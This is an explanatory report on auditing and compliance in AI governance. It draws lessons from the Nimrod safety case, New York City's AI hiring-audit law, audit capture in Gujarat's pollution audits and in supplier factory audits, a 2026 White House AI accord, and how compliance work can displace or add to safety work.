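Nobody noticed, partly because nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe. It had flown for more than 30 years, so writing the safety case seemed like documenting what people already knew. The ministry's team gave the project to a fairly junior person, didn't supervise them enough, and then accepted BAE's work. QinetiQ hadn't read any of BAE's reports when it supported the decision to sign off the work.

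A reviewer who read the reports could have found the open hazards, so the case partly supports more careful checking. The assumption of safety was harder to detect. People who expect to find no hazards search less thoroughly, and a reviewer who only confirms that every hazard has an entry won't notice that. An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption about the sixth.

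### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a legal duty to audit AI can produce very little information. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group:

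impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool recommends 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and comply, although it may then face a lawsuit under other laws.

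In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 had published both.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because its wording lets many of them opt out. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and one other criterion 30% each, needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the interview's to 40%, it can use the same tool without one. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether a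 missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The published audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding an audit may be rational, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more.

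The law did change some behaviour. One company told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether that helped applicants, because the people who replaced the tool may be just as biased, and the law doesn't require them to be audited.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, over the first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints and received very few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

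The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, including doubts about data and auditors' independence. The department's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. Even a perfect review would have missed any employer that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits.

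The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint. It may become more active anyway. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on areas that include algorithmic decisions.

### A truthful audit that misses discrimination

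Even with better enforcement, the calculation can hide disparities when it combines different jobs. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for finance jobs, and the same numbers apply for warehouse jobs. A tool recommends 60 white and 40 Black applicants for the finance jobs, and 40 white and 60 Black applicants for the warehouse jobs. Across both, it recommends half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0, but for the finance jobs alone it is 0.67 for Black applicants.

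*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a less clear-cut version of this in real data. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose software assesses applicants through online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

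The data are from 2018 to 2022, before the New York law took effect, so these are not failures of audits under that law. But the city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from many employers for an audit and doesn't address the difference between overall ratios and ratios for each position. The vendor, the auditor and the employer could all follow the rules and publish a correct figure that hides discrimination in particular jobs.

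Auditors could probably calculate the extra ratios without a new law, because the city's rules leave many decisions about evidence and interpretation to them, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. But employers would be paying for the more detailed audit, and few are likely to ask for one that might show discrimination.

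## Who pays and checks the auditor

New York employers choose and pay the auditors who check their hiring tools, and companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose and pay their certifier. The auditor or certifier is therefore judging a customer it would like to keep. Audit capture occurs when an auditor's judgement shifts towards the interests of the company that selects or pays it. This can happen without a bribe or a conscious lie, because an auditor who gets on well with a client's managers may accept explanations that would not convince a stranger.

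### How clients influence auditors

A company can shop for a lenient auditor, as in Lerner and Tirole's model. Strict auditors then lose business even if no client asks for a false report. Companies also compare prices, and an auditor who spends two days on a job can undercut one who spends five. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites earlier research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition.

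The prospect of repeat business adds to the pressure on a certifier to be lenient. Suppose a client is worth $30,000 in profit over the next three years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. A harsh report then costs the certifier $12,000 on average. If a falsely favourable report has a 1% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the certifier $500,000 in lost business, that report costs only $5,000 on average. A certifier that cared only about money would be lenient. But if somebody rechecked a random fifth of all audits and caught every false report among them, the average cost of a false report would rise to at least $100,000.

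Some auditors also sell advice to the companies they audit. A strict audit would expose any bad advice they gave, and it might lose them a consulting contract worth more than the audit. Short and colleagues cite research in which auditors were more lenient when they also had lucrative services to sell. ISO/IEC 42006, the AI supplement for certifiers, bans most such consulting, but the ban doesn't apply to evaluators whom developers hire outside the ISO system.

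Even an honest auditor's report can be misleading if the audit's scope is narrow. A developer could hire an auditor to examine how it protects customer data but not whether its model helps with cyberattacks.

Auditors also depend on the client for access and evidence. The client hands over the documents, arranges the interviews and usually knows when the auditors are coming. Auditors of AI models are especially dependent, because the developer decides which version outsiders may test, for how long, and whether they can switch off its safeguards to see what the model could do. A tester who writes an embarrassing report may get less access next time.

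### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on audit capture comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had sensible safeguards: audit teams had to renew their approval with the regulator every two years, no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their approval.

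The regulator thought the audit reports were so inaccurate that it barely reviewed them. Industry sued to end the audit requirement and lost; part of its complaint was that the regulator did not follow up on the reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors apparently reported pollution readings they had not taken.

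In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges visited the plants without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely theirs matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

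The colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both systems. Where plants chose their own auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings would attract more attention. The new system cut such false readings by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

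Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when someone other than the plant chose, paid and checked them than when the plant hired them. Much the same people did both kinds of audit, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average levels were modestly lower under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall came from water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Extreme readings at a few plants also contributed a good deal, and capping them reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

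Honest audits reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator was most likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

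More frequent government inspections had less effect on pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same economists, gives preliminary results from a second experiment, which roughly doubled official inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The economists attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from punishment. Chance may also explain part of the difference between the two experiments, since the estimated effect of the inspections was a fall in pollution of about 0.1 standard deviations.

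The new audit system combined four changes, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some rechecking. If nobody rechecked the readings, auditors could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If the fee did not cover the work, even an assigned auditor would have a reason to skip the measurements. Reported pollution jumped at these plants just when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

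They put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. Two years is too short to know whether the people doing the rechecks would eventually collude with auditors too.

AI audits are harder to recheck than emissions audits. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions a week later with the same equipment and expect a similar result. It can also repeat a test of an AI model if the developer keeps the tested version available. But two honest experts could disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, so rechecks would work best for the parts of an audit that produce a number or a log.

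### Which factory inspectors find more violations

Large brands often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on working conditions and send auditors to check. Short and colleagues analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large company conducted at almost 6,000 suppliers. They compared audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of fixed differences between factories, such as size and industry.

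The average audit listed 6.5 violations. When the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, auditors listed 8% fewer. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it listed 4% fewer, even after the researchers accounted for later audits tending to find less. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors concentrate on problems they already know and may grow friendly with managers.

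Audit teams listed more violations when their best-trained member had taken more in-house courses, about one more for every seven additional courses. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. All-female teams listed 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams listed 7% more. Unannounced audits also found slightly more violations than announced ones, but this could be due to chance.

Who paid the auditor had an 8% effect, which is small compared with what happened in Gujarat. The audit company worked to the codes of multinational brands whoever paid the fee, so it had a reputation with them to protect. But the study also had no repeat inspections to compare with, so it could not show how many violations every team missed, only which teams reported more than others.

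Such omissions can be fatal. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the victims, and Short and colleagues note that both clearly violated SA8000. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but the locked exits would have been dangerous in any fire.

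It is unclear from the case which channel of influence, if any, was to blame. The auditors may have been careless, or managers may have unlocked the doors for the visit. But barred windows are easy to see, and recognising the danger takes no special expertise. If an audit can miss them, a clean report on a risk that only difficult tests can detect deserves more suspicion.

### The White House accord

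Six American AI companies have promised to bring in outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company training and deploying frontier models should have controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

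The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although it leaves open the possibility that the measures might eventually become law. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

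*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines the White House published on 3 December. Each of the six companies (with SpaceX listed in place of xAI) has agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. No deadline has been set for the auditors to finish.

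Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. The company might naturally ask the auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be assessing its own advice. The company also sets these standards itself, as it does the risk criteria in ISO/IEC 42001.

The accord's biggest gap concerns the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the same promise even if one's audit was much less rigorous than the other's. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, outside review of auditors' work, and reports that state their scope and limits.

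Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Schellman and A-LIGN both sell such audits, so they would gain from rules that require firms like theirs and exclude cheaper rivals. But the prices in Gujarat support the argument about undercutting, because an auditor who measured everything would have lost money at the usual fee.

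The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from seven AI companies in 2023 were similarly vague. O'Brien and Miller reported that some of them called for third-party oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology.

### What each remedy would fix

Two newer proposals deal specifically with AI systems. One is AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to Desai, its developer AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offer it together with SOC 2, the accountants' report on a company's data controls. The combination includes technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter as risks change.

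The other comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. It has proposed four assurance levels, ranging from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks meant to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could tell from an audit's level how much confidence it can support.

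| Remedy | Channel it mainly closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Consulting sold alongside, and to some extent convenient scopes | The client still chooses and pays |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient auditor, and the need to win repeat business | The client may still control scope and access |
| Payment from a central fund | Dependence on the client's fee | Consulting work and side payments |
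| Disclosure of scope | Readers' mistaken belief that the audit covered everything | The client can still choose a narrow scope |
| Repeat technical testing, as in AIUC-1 | Reliance on the client's documents | The client may choose and pay the tester |
| AVERI's assurance levels | Hidden limits on access and evidence | A developer may settle for a low level |

Gujarat's experience suggests that accreditation, the audit industry's most familiar remedy, is weak by itself. The regulator there approved the auditors and could ban them, yet false reports were common. Auditors' behaviour changed because of a package of measures, one of which was a real chance that somebody would repeat their work. Accreditation bodies could move in that direction by sending a second team to redo part of a random sample of AI audits.

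Assigning auditors to companies is a more radical change. In every existing market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Assignment would also have to work differently for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms, while the accord has six signatories with very different systems. An auditor could spend months learning how one signatory trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where getting to know a client is expensive.

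Longer assignments would mean more returning auditors, whom Short and colleagues found to be less strict. But a 4% drop in reported violations is probably acceptable if a new team would otherwise spend most of its first year learning the basics. The same audit firm could also stay on while replacing some of its auditors.

A central fund would be easier to organise, since all six companies could pay into it under a fixed formula. Somebody independent would have to run it, because if the developers controlled it together, an auditor who upset one of them might worry about how all six would react.

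Disclosing an audit's scope is the easiest of these remedies, and the signatories could do it without waiting for a law. They could publish the auditor's name, the models and risks it examined, any requests for access they refused, and any other business they have with the auditor. A company could still buy a narrow audit, but it would find it harder to present that audit as a broad one.

Technical testing addresses a different weakness, because an auditor who attacks a system directly does not have to rely on a log of someone else's attacks. Repeating the tests every quarter also makes sense when a developer changes its product several times a year. However, AIUC-1 is for AI agents that businesses buy, and a customer-service agent's quarterly passes are poor evidence about whether the underlying model could help to develop a weapon.

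Combining the remedies would therefore be much better than choosing one. A reasonable minimum for frontier developers would be an auditor they cannot dismiss for an unwelcome finding, a fee that covers proper testing, a published scope, and a second team that repeats some of the tests.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Proper audits cost more. Desai warns that smaller firms could be unable to take part if the process becomes too expensive, and wants requirements to match the risks. That is a good reason not to demand frontier-level audits from a company that sells a scheduling assistant, but a weak objection to proper audits of the accord's signatories, which are among the richest companies in the world. The larger burden for them is likely to be delay and the staff time spent explaining their systems to outsiders.

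Secrecy is a harder problem because auditors may need to see unreleased models, security weaknesses and the results of tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. A leak could help competitors or attackers. If an outside body assigned the auditors, a developer would have to reveal its secrets to people it did not choose, perhaps including a firm that works for a rival. The developer could have a limited right to reject an auditor for stated security reasons, much as ISO clients can object to individual auditors. Too broad a right would let developers shop for auditors again, which assignment is meant to prevent.

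Auditors can also work on the developer's premises and computers and publish only a summary. This protects secrets but leaves the developer in control of much of what the auditors see. Requiring auditors to list the evidence they asked for and did not get would help.

Trump raised a related objection after signing the accord, telling reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Few people can test the most advanced models well, and many of them work for the developers or used to. A strict ban on anyone who has worked for a developer or received money from one would exclude many of these people.

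Accountants and certifiers can't fill the gap alone. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither skill qualifies someone to judge everything. Mixed teams seem the obvious answer. An evaluator such as METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, could run or design the technical tests while an audit firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures. Former employees could take part after a waiting period, if they no longer hold shares in the company and the report discloses their former employer.

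## How compliance can displace safety work or add to it

Displacement occurs when compliance work reduces substantive safety work. Lost time is the most obvious cause, since a tester who spends a week answering auditors' questions about the last model can't spend that week looking for dangers in the next one. A safety team may also neglect work that nobody measures, lose some of its own motivation, or lose funding because a certificate has reassured its managers. On the other hand, a new rule may bring money and senior attention that the team had requested for years without success.

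### A safety team's budget

Suppose a frontier developer has a safety team of 40 people who all do substantive work. New rules take up 10 person-years of their time each year. Four of these also reduce risk, for example because the rules require a test that the team should have been running anyway. The other six go into forms, meetings and rewording, so the rules displace six person-years of safety work. But the developer may also hire people because of the rules:

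net change = new posts − (compliance time − compliance time that also reduces risk)

| New posts | Substantive safety work (person-years) | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | −6 |
| 4 | 38 | −2 |
| 8 | 42 | +2 |

The developer needs six new posts to do as much safety work as before, and more than six would increase it. A complaint that compliance takes a quarter of a team's time may therefore be true even if safety work has increased. To judge the complaint, we'd also need to know how much of that time reduced risk and how many of the team's posts exist only because of the rules.

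The calculation treats everyone's time as equally valuable, which is often wrong. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer with more money may still be unable to hire more of them for a year or two. If the six displaced person-years belong to experts whose work is worth twice a new recruit's, the developer loses the equivalent of 12 recruits' work for a year, and filling eight new posts still leaves it four short. The calculation can also overstate the loss, because a sensible manager will take time from the least useful projects first.

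Even if an organization hires more staff, the compliance paperwork may be due this quarter, while the new staff arrive next year and need training from people who are already overworked.

### When several standards overlap

Suppose a company must meet *n* standards that would each cost *c* to meet alone, and that it can reuse a share *r* of its evidence for each standard after the first. The total cost is:

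c[1 + (n − 1)(1 − r)]

With five standards and *r* at 0.7, this comes to 2.2c. A company that started afresh each time would pay 5c.

Reducing duplication can help a safety team as much as hiring. If the 10 person-years in the earlier example come from five such standards, each would take about 4.5 person-years on its own. Raising *r* to 0.9 would cut the total from 10 to about 6.4. If all the time saved was paperwork, displacement would fall from 6 person-years to 2.4, and four new posts would then be enough for a net gain.

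In practice, some standards take more work to meet than others, and *r* varies between pairs of standards. The formula also leaves out the work of tracking differences between standards. Five standards make ten pairs, and whenever a definition changes in one of them, somebody has to check whether the shared evidence still fits.

Assessors also limit how much a company can save. Suppose gathering evidence accounts for 60% of the cost of meeting a standard and dealing with the assessor accounts for the other 40%. If every assessor insists on separate interviews, *r* can't rise above 0.6 however well the company organises its files, and five standards will cost at least 2.6c.

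### Measured and unmeasured work

Even a team with enough time may spend it on the wrong things. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

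The model's central condition is that the tasks compete for the employee's attention, so that doing more of one makes the other more burdensome. Take a tester who documents standard tests, which an auditor can count, and also searches for unexpected dangers, which is much harder to measure. If the employer can measure documentation perfectly and the search not at all, the best reward for an extra hour of documentation is:

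reward = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value of an extra hour of documentation, B₂ is the value of an extra hour of searching, and d is how many hours of searching the tester drops for each extra hour of documentation. (In the original notation, d is C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the employee's cost of effort. If the measurement is imprecise and the employee dislikes risk, the best reward moves closer to zero.)

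Suppose an hour of documentation is worth $100 and the tester gives up half an hour of searching to do it. If an hour of searching is also worth $100, the best reward is $50. If searching is worth $300 an hour, the formula gives −$50, so the employer shouldn't reward documentation at all, even though it is useful and easy to measure.

But d can also be negative, because writing down what a test covered may reveal what it left out and make the next search easier. If each hour of documentation leads to an extra half-hour of searching worth $100 an hour, the best reward rises to $150. So whether compliance displaces other work depends partly on the requirement. Writing release criteria before a test probably helps the tester think, while describing the same test in a fifth format probably doesn't.

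A manager can create the same imbalance, even though auditors don't set testers' pay. If the manager gets into trouble for a nonconformity but never for a danger that nobody noticed, the team will soon learn to focus on avoiding nonconformities.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A developer could hire compliance staff to assemble evidence from the testers' ordinary records and leave the testers to explore. This seems sensible as long as the two groups talk to each other, since otherwise the compliance staff may write tidy assessments of a model they don't understand.

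### Motivation and reassurance

In this model, people do some unrewarded work because they enjoy it or care about it. Safety teams rely heavily on such work, and a formal requirement could weaken the motivation behind it. The best-known evidence comes from a very different setting, ten Israeli day-care centres that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently stopped feeling guilty because they were paying for the extra time.

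An engineer who used to report strange model behaviour out of conscience might similarly come to believe that completing the official reporting form is all that duty requires, and ignore anything that doesn't fit the form. But how parents respond to a fine is weak evidence of how professionals respond to a safety rule. Staff can also see a rule as a sign that the company takes a danger seriously, which could strengthen their motivation.

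False reassurance can displace safety work without taking up any of the team's time. Equifax's subsidiaries took false reassurance from the company's security certificate. At an AI developer, the head of safety might ask for two more testers, and the finance director might refuse because the last audit was clean. In the budget example, losing those two posts would cancel the whole gain from eight new ones, and records of compliance hours would not show the loss.

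### How compliance adds safety work

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, held two panels on cybersecurity rules with 12 industry representatives in May 2025. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) reports mostly complaints, but a few participants said it had been hard to get executives to invest in security before the federal rules existed. Their view deserves some weight because their industries mostly want simpler rules.

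A deadline can have a similar effect. A team may have repeatedly postponed testing its safeguards against outside attackers for a year and a half. If the law requires the test before release, the team has to schedule it, and the person responsible for it has a reason to delay the launch.

Compliance can also lead people to problems they weren't looking for. An inventory might turn up an internal model that nobody has assessed. The state planning laws that Bennear studied seem to have worked this way, though their benefit faded.

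If AI rules work the same way, most of their benefits will come early, since a company's first inventory should reveal more than its fifth. But the forms take about as long to fill out every year, so a requirement that adds safety work at first could displace it later, even if the requirement doesn't change.

### Quality certificates and new ideas

In *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), Mary Benner and Michael Tushman measured something close to displacement in companies' research. They followed firms in the photography and paint industries over 20 years and compared the number of ISO 9000 quality certificates each firm held with the kinds of patents it received.

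The researchers measured how much each patent built on knowledge the firm had already used in earlier patents. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Benner's business school, photography firms with more certificates received significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge that was new to them. The pattern in paint was similar but weaker. In photography, even patents that drew up to about 40% on familiar knowledge became less common, while those that drew on it for 80% or more became more common.

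In both industries, more certificates were associated with more patents that built on the firm's existing knowledge. Certification was therefore associated with a shift towards small improvements, which are easier to plan and measure, rather than a decline in every kind of innovation.

This is a correlation, and firms that had already chosen to focus on efficiency may have been more eager to get certificates. Patents also aren't safety work. Still, the comparison with AI safety is reasonable. Running an established test on each new model is like making a small improvement, while looking for a kind of danger that nobody has described yet requires new knowledge. A safety team needs both, but new models may bring dangers that the established tests don't cover. Photography firms were in a similar position in the 1990s, when digital cameras were beginning to replace film.

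*Exploitation, Exploration, and Process Management*, a later theoretical article by Benner and Tushman (2003), argued that firms should keep process management away from exploratory work. A developer could follow this advice by having its management system cover release testing but not exploratory research. But then no auditor would notice if the developer stopped doing that research.

### Safety clutter

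In a 2018 paper, Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues coined the term *safety clutter* for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the actual work safer. Clutter can come from duplication, from applying a rule for one dangerous job to every job, or from specifying a task in more detail than it needs.

According to the paper, this happens because adding a safety activity is much easier than removing one. None of the organisations in the study demanded evidence before adding an activity, according to *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an article from myosh, a company that sells safety-management software. Even attempts to simplify were likely to make things worse, because they led to rules that were too general. For example, a company might replace four specific forms with one general form, then require it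 for jobs that had never needed a form.

Fear of blame probably also keeps useless checks in place. If a manager drops one and an accident follows, people will ask about the check, not the hours staff had spent on it. Lingard writes in *What is safety clutter, really?* that construction companies worry that their systems have become bloated but are reluctant to cut them back.

Clutter also builds up between organisations, for example when a client and a regulator each want their own version of a contractor's safety plan. SHINe, a research group at RMIT University in Australia, is studying this in construction. Its backers include large builders, which would like fewer demands on their time, but also a government safety regulator.

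The concept of safety clutter explains how useless work accumulates, but not how many accidents a company would avoid by removing it. People will also disagree about what counts as clutter. In *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast about the paper, Rae says that if two activities perform the same function, at least one of them must be unnecessary. That is true of two forms that record the same information, but not of two teams that independently try to get past a model's safeguards, because the second may succeed where the first failed.

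### Overlapping cybersecurity rules in the United States

Americans have complained about overlapping cybersecurity rules for many years, and auditors have counted some of the overlaps. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) compared the rules that four federal agencies imposed on state governments in exchange for access to federal data. Of the 680 requirements in the sample, 390 had a "conflicting parameter", meaning a specific value that differed from at least one other agency's. The share ranged from 49% at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services to 79% at the Social Security Administration.

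In several of GAO's examples, a state could obey all four agencies at once by following the strictest rule, although the word "conflicting" suggests that it couldn't. The last column below is worked out from the other four.

| Requirement | Medicare and Medicaid | FBI | Tax service (IRS) | Social Security | What satisfies all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep audit records | 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 3 years, preferably 7 | 10 years |
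| Lock an account after failed logins | 3 within 15 minutes | No more than 5 | No more than 3 within 120 minutes | Between 3 and 5 | 3 within 120 minutes |
| Train users in security | Every year | Within 6 months, then every 2 years | Every year | Every year | Within 6 months, then every year |

Following the strictest rule can still be expensive, and someone has to work out which rule is strictest. One state said differences between the rules forced it to run several separate computing environments and buy extra equipment for them.

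Twenty-four states estimated that at least 188 federal assessments between 2016 and 2018 had cost them between $43.8 million and $67 million, or roughly $230,000 to $360,000 each. Several state security chiefs described giving different agencies the same network diagrams and answering the same questions about passwords. One state official said that dealing with differences between agencies' requirements left less time for securing the state's data. This is a direct claim that compliance displaced security work, but nobody measured the effect.

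GAO surveyed 55 state security chiefs, and 50 replied. They knew the problem well but also had a stake in the survey's findings. The association of state chief information officers called harmonising these rules its top advocacy priority (NASCIO, 2020).

In 2023 the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the US president, asked for comments on overlapping rules. ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) covers 86 responses, many from trade associations. In one, a council representing the financial sector said that many of the sector's security chiefs spent from 30% to more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance.

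This figure covers the chiefs' own time, not their teams', and dealing with regulators is part of a chief's job. It includes all compliance, not only the duplicated part, and some of that work presumably improved security. The council was also asking for relief. ONCD itself favoured harmonisation, and one of its officials, Leiserson (2024), told a Senate committee that effective rules keep the compliance burden low while reducing as much risk as possible. But the office says its summary doesn't represent its own views.

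Participants in GAO's panels made similar claims about whole teams. In May 2025, a few of the 12 participants (GAO's term for two to four) said that compliance took upwards of 50% of their staff's time. One participant said that an organisation in its sector could have seven auditors asking for the same information. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026) reports that several members of a later seven-person panel thought duplicated reporting left less time for responding to incidents or strengthening defences. GAO chose the participants from industry organisations and didn't check their figures.

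Estimates of how long compliance takes can differ greatly depending on who makes them. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) puts the time a bank needs to report one suspicious transaction at 21.41 hours, while the government's estimate was 1.98 hours. The institute lobbies for banks, so it had a reason to estimate high, and the government had written the rule, so it had a reason to estimate low. They may also have counted different steps. For example, only one may have included the investigation that comes before the report.

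GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026), the latest count, found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Eighty of them require companies to report incidents, security plans or the results of audits. GAO calls these requirements only "potentially duplicative" because it checked whether regulations required the same type of report, not whether the same company had to send it twice. For example, seven of the regulations that require security plans apply to transport, but they cover different kinds, so a railway doesn't have to follow the rules for aircraft.

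On this evidence, overlapping rules very likely waste skilled people's time. We can't tell how much security was lost as a result, because none of these surveys compared breaches or defences at organisations with heavier and lighter compliance burdens. The evidence also comes from banks, utilities and state governments rather than AI developers. Holden Karnofsky has described compliance pressure inside Anthropic, but that came largely from the company's own policy. A frontier developer could learn more by having its safety team log its hours for three months and mark which compliance tasks changed a test, a safeguard or a release decision.

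### Reducing duplication without repeating mistakes

ONCD distinguishes two remedies. Harmonisation means regulators agree on a common requirement, such as which kinds of two-factor authentication are acceptable. Reciprocity, or mutual recognition, means one regulator accepts another's finding that a company has met the requirement. Reciprocity saves the company more time because it removes whole assessments, but GAO's 2025 panels thought it had made the least progress.

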